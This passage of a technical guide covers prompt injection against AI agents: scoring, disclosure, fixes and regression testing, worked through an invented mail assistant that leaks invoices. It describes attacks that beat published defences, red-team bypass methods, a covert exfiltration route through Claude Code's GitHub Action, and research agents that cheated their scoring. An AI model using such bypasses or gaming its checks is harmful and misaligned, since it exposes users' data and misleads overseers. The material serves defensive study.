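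Suppose the assistant has the open permissions in the record above. The attacker works over the internet and needs no privileges or special conditions. Complexity is high because finding words that work takes skill and trial and error, which is the reasoning OWASP applies to a similar prompt injection. User interaction is "active" because the user has to request the summary, although an assessor could defend "passive" because the user never knowingly touches the malicious message. Harm to confidentiality is high because an outsider can obtain any document, and harm to integrity is high because the assistant sends mail that nobody authorised. There is no harm to availability or to other systems. The assessor writes each answer as a short code, such as VC:H for high harm to confidentiality and VI:H for high harm to integrity, and joins the 11 codes into one string.

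*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes how software condenses this string into a six-digit code and looks the code up in a table of 270 precomputed scores. The score here is 7.4 out of 10, which is rated High. Low runs up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical from 9.0. Because the calculation is fixed, assessors can disagree only about the answers they enter.

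Suppose another customer runs the same assistant under tighter permissions. It can read only messages the user selects, and the user must approve every outgoing message. An attacker could still get an invoice, but only if the user had selected it and then approved the email without looking. An assessor would change VC:H and VI:H to VC:L and VI:L, for low impact, and the score would drop to 2.1, or Low. The model and the malicious email are the same in both cases, so a report that omits the deployer's settings could support either grade.

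The same problem affects any general score for prompt injection. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied an older version of CVSS to eight prompt-injection attacks and got scores from 5.9 to 9.3. It rated the integrity impact high for all eight and the confidentiality impact low or none. The main worry for a mail assistant is the loss of confidential documents, so none of the eight scores would carry over.

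CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works, either. An attack that succeeds 12 times in 40 can get the same CVSS string as one that succeeds all 40 times. According to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, CVSS also doesn't reflect how easily planted text can hijack an agent, or how one risk amplifies another. In *SkillVetBench*, data exposure in agent skills scored 1.84 under CVSS and supply-chain risk scored 2.30. Both scores are rated Low, but both risks received a "suspicious" verdict on the benchmark's own scale for agents. The danger came from instructions to send data out and from code that the skill fetched while running. The new scale was designed to differ from CVSS, so this disagreement can't settle which grade better predicts harm.

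### What OWASP's scoring proposal changes

OWASP's proposal for agents, AIVSS (version 0.8), keeps the CVSS score as its starting point and adds to it according to what the agent can do. An assessor rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, variability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. With *C* for the CVSS score and *F* for the sum of the factors, the formula is:

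AIVSS = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*T* stands for the state of the threat and is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones, and 0.67 with strong, validated ones. The term (10 − *C*) is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the agent's capabilities add part of that gap to the score.

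The invented finding comes out as follows, with *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1.

| | Open permissions | Tight permissions |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 7.4 (High) | 2.1 (Low) |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | 1 | 0.5 |
| Natural language and variability (1 each) | 2 | 2 |
| Context, opacity and memory (0.5 each) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Identity, other agents, self-modification | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of factors | 5.5 | 4 |
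| Amount added | 2.6 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 1.39 | 7.9 × 0.40 × 0.97 = 3.07 |
| AIVSS score | 8.8 (High) | 5.2 (Medium) |

The order is sensible, but the safer setup receives the larger addition because its CVSS score is further below the maximum. OWASP advises teams to restrict the deployment before working on the underlying flaw when the addition is much larger than the CVSS score. The tightly restricted assistant comes close to meeting that condition, with 3.07 added to a CVSS score of 2.1. An assessor could also lower the total to 4.3 by treating the approval step as a partial mitigation, but this would count the step twice because it has already lowered the autonomy rating.

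The formula pushes most findings towards the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten worked examples, which use the default of weak or no mitigation, CVSS alone rates three findings Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. With the formula's additions, seven are Critical and three High. These ratings may be a fair warning about poorly protected agents, but they don't help a team decide which of the seven critical findings to fix first.

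AIVSS doesn't account for the success rate either, although OWASP argues in its introduction for thinking about probability. The variability factor can even give a lower score to an attack that succeeds more often. If the assistant forwarded the invoice every time, its variability rating would fall from 1 to 0, and the AIVSS score with open permissions would fall from 8.8 to 8.5.

Assessors seem to apply the system consistently. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payment protocol for agents, eight people from universities and industry answered the CVSS and AIVSS questions for a set of threats. Pairs of raters agreed on the severity band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the band from the original assessor's answers. However, the pairwise figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and raters can agree easily when most ratings are Critical or High.

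OWASP advises users to compare severity bands and ignore small differences in the decimals. It also advises against averaging scores across findings, because the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. The same caution applies to the formula, which adds ten rough ratings as if each were worth the same. OWASP describes the 0.67 value for strong mitigations as provisional. For now, the AIVSS factors are more useful than the score because they make the assessor write down what the agent may do.

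The success rate should be recorded next to the grade as a separate number. Some recipients use it to decide whether to accept a report. When OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty, a public programme that pays for reports of AI misuse and safety problems, it required that prompt injections against its agents work at least 50% of the time. A flaw that appears in 12 of 40 runs (30%) would not qualify. The threshold presumably saves staff from investigating reports they can't reproduce, but an attacker can send the email again. If each email works 30% of the time and the runs are independent, at least one of two emails will work 51% of the time. A fairer rule for agents would consider how many tries a real attacker gets.

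### Who has to fix it

The model developer, the harness maker, and the deployer (the company that gives the assistant to its staff) could each stop the invoice from leaving, but they control different things and need different evidence.

| Recipient | What it can change | What its report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model follows text in a stranger's message | Model version, the prompts the model received, results in other harnesses |
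| Harness maker | Whether a request to mail an unknown address goes through | Harness version, log of tool calls, the missing check |
| Deployer | What the assistant can read, and whether the user approves outgoing mail | Permission settings, documents at risk |

Testers can often narrow down the cause by swapping parts. If they put other models into the same harness and the invoice still goes out, the harness is missing a check. If the same model follows planted instructions in several harnesses, the model's developer needs to know. Both are true of the invented assistant, so the testers have to send at least two reports about what looks like one flaw.

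Reporting a flaw to only the model developer or only the harness maker is risky. If the testers tell only the model developer, it may train the next version to ignore that kind of instruction, but the harness will still send mail to any stranger once somebody finds a wording that works. If they tell only the harness maker, every other product built on the model keeps the weakness. Attacks often work on competing models too, so those developers also need a report. Zhu and colleagues estimate that warning a dozen organisations could take a conscientious researcher a day or more of filling in forms.

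Recipients may also have good reason to grade the same flaw differently. A deployer that tightly limits its agent's permissions can rate it Low. The model developer doesn't know what its thousands of customers allow their agents to do, so it would be wise to grade for the least careful of them.

Ownership can be unclear even within a company. OpenAI warns that its staff may move reports between its safety and security programmes "depending on scope and ownership". Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted reports to arrive marked for the right internal team, such as security, privacy or user support. In the invented case, it makes sense for one named person at the deployer to stay responsible for the whole finding while other companies work on their parts, because the leaked invoices would be the deployer's.

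### When a vendor may call a behaviour expected

A vendor can also reply that the system works as designed, so there is nothing to fix. If a flaw is something that allows a policy violation, the vendor is claiming that none of its policies forbids the behaviour.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Where policies addressed these risks, prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, harmful output 45%, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) 27%, and made-up facts 17%. Most of the 320 public incidents they studied involving these vendors concerned harmful or false content, which was in scope less often than prompt injection.

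A company can leave a type of flaw out of its rewards programme and still acknowledge and record it. If it paid for every report of a false statement by its chatbot, it would soon run out of money or of staff to read the reports. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme but runs private campaigns on certain kinds, including those involving biological risks.

One recent dispute concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under one of its connection methods, a configuration file can contain a command that starts a program on the user's computer. OX Security, a security company, reported that attackers could exploit this. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) describes a case in which a developer visits a malicious website, hidden text on the page reaches the coding assistant, and the assistant proposes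 a change to the configuration file. Windsurf, an AI code editor, made the change and ran the command without asking the developer for approval.

Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a popular framework for agents, all replied that the behaviour was by design. According to TechTalks, their main argument is that a universal standard shouldn't restrict what developers can run. The argument has some merit, because a protocol for starting local programs has to be able to start them, and a list of permitted commands that suited one product would break another. The companies that build products on MCP also know much more about their users than the protocol's designers do.

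The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion piece, presents the critics' case. The researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the protocol itself, while tools and agents that use MCP had accumulated ten CVEs of high or critical severity. They claimed that as many as 200,000 servers were at risk and that one fix to the protocol could have protected software with more than 150 million downloads. The researchers have a reason to make their discovery look large, but ten separate repairs for one design decision do suggest that the decision creates a lot of work for everyone downstream. The article treats Anthropic's reply as part of a pattern. It also reports that researchers hijacked agents on GitHub and that three vendors paid bounties for the findings without publishing advisories.

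In a reply quoted by The Register, Anthropic calls the behaviour an explicit part of how such servers work and adds, "we believe this design does not represent a secure default." A designer can intend a behaviour and still regard it as unsafe unless someone adds protection. Calling such a behaviour "expected" describes the designer's intent, but users want to know who will protect them.

Piao and colleagues describe a view that avoids the argument over intentions. On this view, the mechanism doesn't matter, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL or English. This works well for Windsurf, where a stranger's text caused a program to run on the developer's machine. It works less well for a rude joke or a wrong date, because people disagree about whether the outcome breaks any rule. For those cases, reviewers need a written standard, such as the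 developer's documentation.

A vendor can reasonably call a finding "expected" when the user asked for the action, or when the vendor has plainly told deployers which safeguard they must add and they are able to add it. The claim is much weaker when an outsider triggered the action and the user had no chance to refuse. In the case of the invented assistant, a stranger made the request, and the policy in the record lets only the user choose where mail goes. It is therefore not enough for the maker to reply, truthfully, that the product forwards mail on request. If the maker's manual tells deployers to switch on approval for outgoing mail, the finding is still a flaw, but the deployer has to fix it.

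## How agent flaws are fixed, and why fixes fail against variants

The quickest way to fix the invented invoice finding is to block the email that the testers saved. A filter could delete any message that contains its exact text. This would stop the reported attack every time, but an attacker could get past the filter by changing a few words.

Few engineers would stop there, but subtler fixes can have the same weakness if they block the reported input without removing the conditions that made it work. The invoice attack relied on two conditions. The model followed instructions from strangers, and the harness didn't check recipients. Removing either condition would stop this attack however it was worded. David C doubts that anyone can fully remove the first, but engineers know how to write the missing check.

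One way to tell the two kinds of fix apart is to assume, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows exactly how the fix works. Such an attacker can get past the text filter by rewording the message, but if the mail server refuses unlisted recipients, the attacker still has to find a way onto the list.

### Changed instructions, further training and classifiers

The easiest fix is to change the model's instructions. For example, an engineer can add a sentence to the system prompt saying that incoming mail is information and never a command. In a more elaborate version called "spotlighting", the harness marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from real instructions. In another, "prompt sandwiching", the harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Engineers can add any of these without retraining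 the model, but none is guaranteed to work, because the rest of the prompt, including the attacker's text, still influences what the model does. These changes usually make the model only slightly less useful, though one line Anthropic added about reply length lowered Claude's score on an evaluation by 3%.

In revision 19 of the assistant's system prompt, the invented team told the model never to act on requests in incoming mail. The saved email no longer worked in any of 60 runs, but reworded versions still extracted an invoice in 9 of 150. If each reworded message has a 6% chance of success, an attacker who sends a dozen has a better than even chance of getting at least one invoice.

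Further training changes the model itself. Its developer collects examples of attacks, pairs them with the right response, and adjusts the model's weights to make that response more likely. Every product that uses the new version then gets the improvement, which a customer's system prompt could not achieve. However, only someone with access to the weights can do this, and customers have to wait for the next version. Training makes attacks like those in the examples less likely to succeed, but it may not help against others. It can also make the model worse at other work or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

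A classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that checks text entering or leaving the agent and blocks whatever it rates as an attack. It can be added without changing the agent, but it raises false alarms. A supplier who writes "please send the March invoice to our new accounts address" may be honest, yet the message looks much like an attack. A classifier strict enough to catch every malicious version would also block many legitimate messages.

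### What happened when attackers adapted to the defences

Developers of all three kinds of fix have reported excellent test results. Fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a retest of 12 such defences in October 2025. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), argues that most of the original tests were too easy, because developers had replayed a fixed list of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack program that was not adapted to the defence.

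In the retest, the researchers looked at each defence first, then chose the attack method they thought most likely to beat it and gave it plenty of computing power. Like CART, their automated attacks used the results of earlier attempts to improve the next ones. The search version had a language model rewrite the most promising candidates, while the reinforcement-learning version updated the attacking model's weights based on what worked. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. They checked successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had succeeded only by exploiting flaws in the scoring program.

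| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against prompt injection | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against prompt injection | 96% |
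| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the incoming text disrupts a secret task | Every case tried |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. On AgentDojo, the stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%.

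The successful attacks varied by defense. Against Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, an attacker could present the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete first. Repeating the request then didn't help, because the model treated the action as part of that request. The trained models often failed against text that imitated system messages. Many of the texts that classifiers missed looked like routine office policy.

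The MELON defence runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from planted text, because the second run didn't include the user's request. Attackers who knew this wrote text that made the agent behave differently in the two runs. Attackers who didn't know it still succeeded 76% of the time, because some of their texts happened to trigger the harmful call only in the normal run.

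These figures don't mean that an ordinary criminal would succeed 95% of the time, because the attackers could try repeatedly at great expense, and when they attacked classifiers they saw a confidence score after each try, which a vendor could keep secret. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, and some of the tests measured jailbreaks or altered answers rather than harmful actions by an agent. But withholding the scores is weak protection, since human contestants with only limited feedback still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On one selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in each scenario at least one contestant succeeded.

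For the invented assistant, the retest suggests that 9 in 150 is a low estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. The attacker can't read the assistant's replies but can see whether an invoice arrives and adjust the next message accordingly.

All 12 defences are designed either to make a model ignore an attack or to detect the attack in time. None restricts what the agent is allowed to do, so the retest gives no reason to doubt fixes that do. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers a useful part of a larger defence because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

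### Training against new attacks in a loop

Developers can respond to adaptive attackers with adaptive training. An automated attacker looks for new attacks on the current model, the developer trains the model to resist them, and the attacker starts again on the improved version. Nasr and colleagues draw on a decade of work with image classifiers to explain why this should work better than one round of training. Image models trained on a fixed set of attacks soon failed against new ones, whereas models trained on attacks generated afresh during training became meaningfully more robust, though only against the types of attack generated. The effectiveness of this loop therefore depends on its attacker, and the CART results showed that changing the attacking model can greatly reduce the number of failures found.

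Anthropic has tried to automate the search for training methods that fix flaws. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. These included prompt injection, jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

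The score was designed to discourage narrow fixes. On each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They then combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not make up for missing one form of the failure by doing very well on another. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, disguised harmful requests in three quite different ways.

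Chen and colleagues checked in three ways whether the fixes held beyond these benchmarks. They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. They ran Petri, an auditing tool that invents scenarios to try to draw out the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns, and the trained models did better in almost every combination of failure and number of turns. They also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. The Petri test is the cleanest of the three because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to carry forward.

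When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Training on one form of a failure taught the model to avoid that form, but changing the underlying behaviour took training on several different forms. A developer who trained a model on the invented invoice email alone could expect it to learn to handle that email but not variants of it.

The study doesn't show that the fixes would work against attackers like those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Its hidden benchmark is a fixed set of cases, and a five-turn audit is much shorter than a search that uses a lot of computing power. The usefulness check was also loose. It covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and it rejected a method only if the trained model's whole confidence interval fell below the original's, so a mail assistant that had stopped forwarding invoices for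 its own user could pass.

The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program reviewing its proposal (some attempts did more than one of these). None of the 39 became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more worrying possibility, that automated research will produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing failures that benchmarks can already measure. But their method needs someone else to find and measure the flaw first.

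Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures that the humans addressed. The comparison favors the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. In a trial on a much larger model, which may matter more to developers, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's score in Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains last through further training on other tasks, which any developer who continues training the model would need to know.

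### Permissions, isolation and removal

The remaining fixes leave the model as it is and change what its output can cause.

A permission check is ordinary code that compares each action the model requests with a rule. In the invented case, the harness would compare every recipient with a list of addresses the user has approved, and ask the user about any other. All nine reworded emails would then have failed, because the outside address isn't on the list and the wording of an email can't change that. If every outgoing message passes through the check, it guarantees that the agent can't email a stranger without the user's approval, which revision 19 of the system prompt can't guarantee.

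The guarantee has limits. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox has an address that is already on the list. If the assistant can edit the user's contacts and the harness reads its list from there, a planted instruction could make the assistant add a new address and then send the invoice to it, so the list has to be somewhere the assistant can't write. The model also still follows strangers' instructions, which could make it delete a message or write a false summary. The check also takes time. A sales representative who writes to new people all day would see an approval box for each one and would soon click through without reading it.

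Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that holds only the files it needs, and a network rule lets it connect only to listed addresses. The agent can then no longer install a package or look something up unless someone has allowed that site in advance. Isolation tends to fail where two supposedly separate parts share something. Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, found an example in OpenAI's own code repository. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on his August 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes one Codex run that read bug reports from strangers and a second run, which held a credential, that then worked in the same folder. The first run could leave a file there that the second would load as instructions. OpenAI gave the two runs separate copies of the project and made the sandbox read-only.

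The most drastic fix is to remove the capability. An assistant that can't send mail can't send anyone an invoice, but it can't answer the user's mail either. Removal fails if another tool can do the same job, or if people keep using the old version. The second problem arose with a flaw that researchers at AIR discovered in May 2026, which let four coding agents be tricked into running a different version of a plugin from the one users had reviewed. Anthropic and OpenAI released patches. Google deprecated its agent, Gemini CLI, which leaves every existing installation exposed indefinitely, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

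NVIDIA's red team prefers controls of this kind to anything that relies on the model. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. When the testers could exploit an agent, they usually found one or more of the same four faults:

- People who should have had no access to the agent could give it orders.
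- Its tools could run any code an attacker supplied.
- Nothing limited its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and keys as plain text.

The most common fix the testers encountered was a system prompt warning the model against risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. They regularly got past both by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system, by working up to a forbidden request in small steps, or by hiding a harmful action inside a routine one, such as installing a package. A judge model tends to approve package installations because developers do them all the time, but a package can contain any code. For the same reason, the team has limited faith in lists of permitted commands.

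Network limits slowed the testers but didn't stop them. Without a direct connection to the machine, the testers had to persuade the agent to do everything, and it sometimes began refusing and had to be restarted. In several cases they still got the secrets, because the agent could read them and repeated them in the chat. NVIDIA therefore advises keeping long-lived credentials away from agents and issuing short-lived ones with narrow permissions when a task needs them.

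NVIDIA does not report how often each fault appeared or each control held, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own product. But its distrust of prompts and judge models is consistent with the retest of the 12 defences, which used quite different methods.

### Three patches for Claude Code's GitHub Action

Ordinary code can also enforce the wrong rule. Anthropic offers a GitHub Action, an automated job that runs Claude Code inside a software project when, for example, someone mentions it in a bug report. On a public project, almost anyone can do this. The job holds credentials for the project, and no person approves its individual steps. Anthropic's documentation warns that prompt injection attacks may get past the action's cleaning of the input, so security depends on the harness.

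Meged attacked it three times, and the notes on his talk describe three patches over about three months. In the first round, the default settings approved a few commands in advance, and 23 checks looked for signs that someone had smuggled in something else. Meged found a permitted command with a legitimate option that made it run another program. The checks passed it because nothing in the text looked suspicious, so he could take the job's credentials. Anthropic responded by removing most command-line access.

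The second round exploited a mismatch between two lists in Claude Code. The first contained read-only commands that Claude Code approved automatically, and the second was supposed to confine those commands to the project's folder. The second list was shorter, so some commands could read files anywhere on the machine. Anthropic at first replied that the issue was outside its threat model and that the restriction had never been meant as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to get data out. Meged then showed that a reporting feature would publish the secrets along with the agent's other results. Anthropic blocked that route, but the commands could still read files outside the project's folder.

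In the third round, Meged could still read the secrets and needed only another way to send them out. Anthropic had approved about 98 websites in advance so that the agent could look up documentation. On one of these sites, anyone can create pages, and visits to a page leave a publicly visible trace. Meged could spell out a secret by controlling which pages the agent visited, without the agent contacting any server he controlled.

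The public record covers this last round. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists versions from 0.2.54 up to the fix in 2.1.163 as affected, and rates the flaw Medium, with a CVSS score of 6.0. It explains that Claude Code had approved the whole website, including pages an attacker controlled. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces the 17 June advisory, which credits Novee and notes that users with automatic updates already had the fix. The CVE followed on 23 June, with no known use by real attackers. The account of the first two rounds comes from Meged, whose company works on automated penetration testing. Underhill's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) also reports that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned the CVE.

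In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says that each patch closed the specific hole, but that he could also learn from it: "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved". He thinks that paying a bounty for each bypass encourages a company to treat every finding as separate and closed, even when the same weakness causes them all.

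The second patch supports him. Once Anthropic knew that an outsider could make the agent read files anywhere on the machine, it could have blocked that access or moved the credentials. Instead, it blocked only the one way of sending them out that Meged had demonstrated. That left him to look for another, and a computer with a network connection has many ways to send out a short string of characters.

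Other researchers reached similar secrets by other routes. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security told Anthropic in January about a flaw that could have given an attacker write access to the Action's code, which thousands of projects use. Anthropic fixed the main bypass within four days and made further changes through the spring. In June, Microsoft (2026) described another way the Action could expose its secrets. In all these cases, a program that held credentials was reading text from strangers. NVIDIA's advice to keep credentials out of an agent's reach addresses that problem directly, unlike a better list of safe commands or websites.

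When Meged found a comparable flaw in Gemini CLI, Google rated it 10.0, the highest CVSS score, and made a broader fix, changing which projects and settings the agent trusts when no person is present. Underhill describes this as a breaking change, meaning it can stop existing setups from working until their owners adjust them. Narrow patches spare customers that trouble, which is one reason a vendor may prefer a series of them even when it knows the underlying cause.

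## Regression tests for a system that behaves differently on each run

A regression test is a test, based on an earlier finding, that a team reruns after each change to check whether the flaw has returned. In ordinary software, one run is usually enough because the same input gives the same result. An agent may ignore a malicious email twice and obey it the third time, so its team has to decide how many times to run each test and what it can conclude if every run passes.

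Developers seem to write few such tests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, privacy and similar requirements. Many teams have monitoring tools that display every step of a run, but they rarely turn what they see into automatic checks. As a result, a flaw that a developer has fixed can return without any test catching it.

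### Turning the invoice finding into a test

The record of the invented finding already holds the malicious email, the user's request and the version numbers. The team also needs the same starting environment for every run, so it saves a copy of the test mailbox, the contact list, the tool list and the date the assistant sees, and restores this copy each time. Otherwise, an invoice forwarded in one run would stay in the Sent folder, where the model could read it during the next.

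Before relying on the stored email, the team should confirm that it still works on the unfixed version. Attacks that succeed once may fail later, as Dziemian and colleagues found when they reran successful attacks from their contest on the same models. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again. Almost any fix would pass a test built on an attack that rarely works. The invoice email worked in 12 of 40 runs, so 60 runs of an unfixed assistant would almost certainly expose the flaw.

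Next, the team defines the forbidden outcome as a message sent to an address the user has not chosen. A program can check for this in the mail server's log, which avoids the mistakes a judge model might make. The check also catches an assistant that types the invoice amounts into a message instead of attaching the invoice. Huo and colleagues mention two benchmarks, τ-bench and OSWorld, that also examine the state an agent leaves behind and not only its final answer. Some failures don't change anything on the server. If a planted instruction makes the assistant write a false summary, for example, a person or a model has to read the summary to detect the failure.

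The team then adds reworded versions of the attack. The testers have to write most of these and keep them hidden from the engineers. Engineers need a few examples to understand the problem, but if they see every rewording, they can block those particular wordings and leave the weakness in place. Whenever a hidden rewording succeeds and the testers show it to the engineers, the testers have to write a new one to replace it.

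An assistant that refused to send any mail would pass every test so far. The team therefore includes harmless tasks, such as "Send the March invoice to my accountant," and a real supplier's message that the user wants answered. AgentDojo, the benchmark that CAISI used for its hijacking tests, pairs every planted instruction with a legitimate task, so testers can record both whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. The team also needs runs with no attack, since a new filter may cause most of its problems with ordinary mail.

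### Replaying a recorded run

If the team adds the recipient check to the harness, it can test that check without running the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that records each model call, tool call and decision about what to do next in an agent's run, because these are the points where a rerun might differ. A developer later chooses which of these steps to execute again with new code, and the program supplies the recorded results for the rest.

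In the invoice case, the program would give the current harness the model's recorded request to mail the invoice. The old harness would fail the test because it sends the message, and the new one would pass because it blocks it. Replaying the recorded result of every step would be simpler, but the test would repeat the old failure whether or not anyone had added a check, because the harness code would never run.

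Chawla and Koul tried the method on six incidents they built themselves. In one, an agent emailed too wide an audience, and the repair was a list of permitted recipients. In another, an agent asked to make a trade of about $1,000 sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. All six tests failed on the faulty code, passed on the repaired code, and still passed after harmless edits to the repaired code. The whole set ran in 3.6 milliseconds with no paid calls to a model, so a team could run such tests every time an engineer saves a change.

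They then introduced 192 small errors into the repaired code, one at a time, and the tests failed on 51. Another 31 errors changed only details the tests were designed not to check, such as a status label. The remaining 110 made no difference to the recorded case. None of the 192 errors allowed the recorded unsafe action without causing a test to fail, but the 110 that made no difference show how little one recording covers. For example, a recipient check that blocked only the attacker's recorded address would pass the invoice replay. The team should also run the check on other addresses, including one that differs from an approved address by a single letter.

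The six incidents used simulated models, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how many real faults it would catch. A replay that supplies the model's old request also doesn't show what the current model would do with the email. To learn that, the team has to run the current model on the email many times and count the outcomes.

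### What 0 of 60 supports

NIST argues in its report AI 800-3 that evaluations of language models are more statistically sound when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results. The calculations below use the simplest one, which assumes that runs are independent and that the attack succeeds with the same probability *p* every time. Restoring the mailbox and opening a new session before each run make these assumptions more reasonable, though runs made in the same hour still share the same busy server.

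The fix in this invented example clearly had an effect. The attack succeeded in 12 of 40 runs before the fix and 0 of 60 after it. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of all 12 successes falling in the first 40 of those 100 runs would be about 5 in a million.

How rare the flaw has become is much less certain. The probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

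*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than a few dozen runs this is close to 3/*n*. With 60 runs it comes to 4.9%, so the clean retest is compatible with an assistant that still obeys the email nearly one time in 20.

An attacker can also send the email more than once. The chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is about 63% when *p* is 4.9%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
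|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 33% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a team that wants to say "below 0.1%" needs 2,995 runs without a success. The cost depends on the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on regression testing for agents, puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 2,995 runs would cost roughly $15,000 to $45,000. The simple agents in the report's experiments cost less than half a cent per run, which would bring the total below $15. A mail assistant that reads a few messages would probably cost closer to the lower figure.

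For the reworded attacks, 9 successes in 150 runs give a rate of 6%. The uncertainty around a rate like this is usually expressed as a Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and rates near zero than the textbook "plus or minus" formula. With *r* for the observed rate and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

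Here the interval runs from 3.2% to 11.0%.

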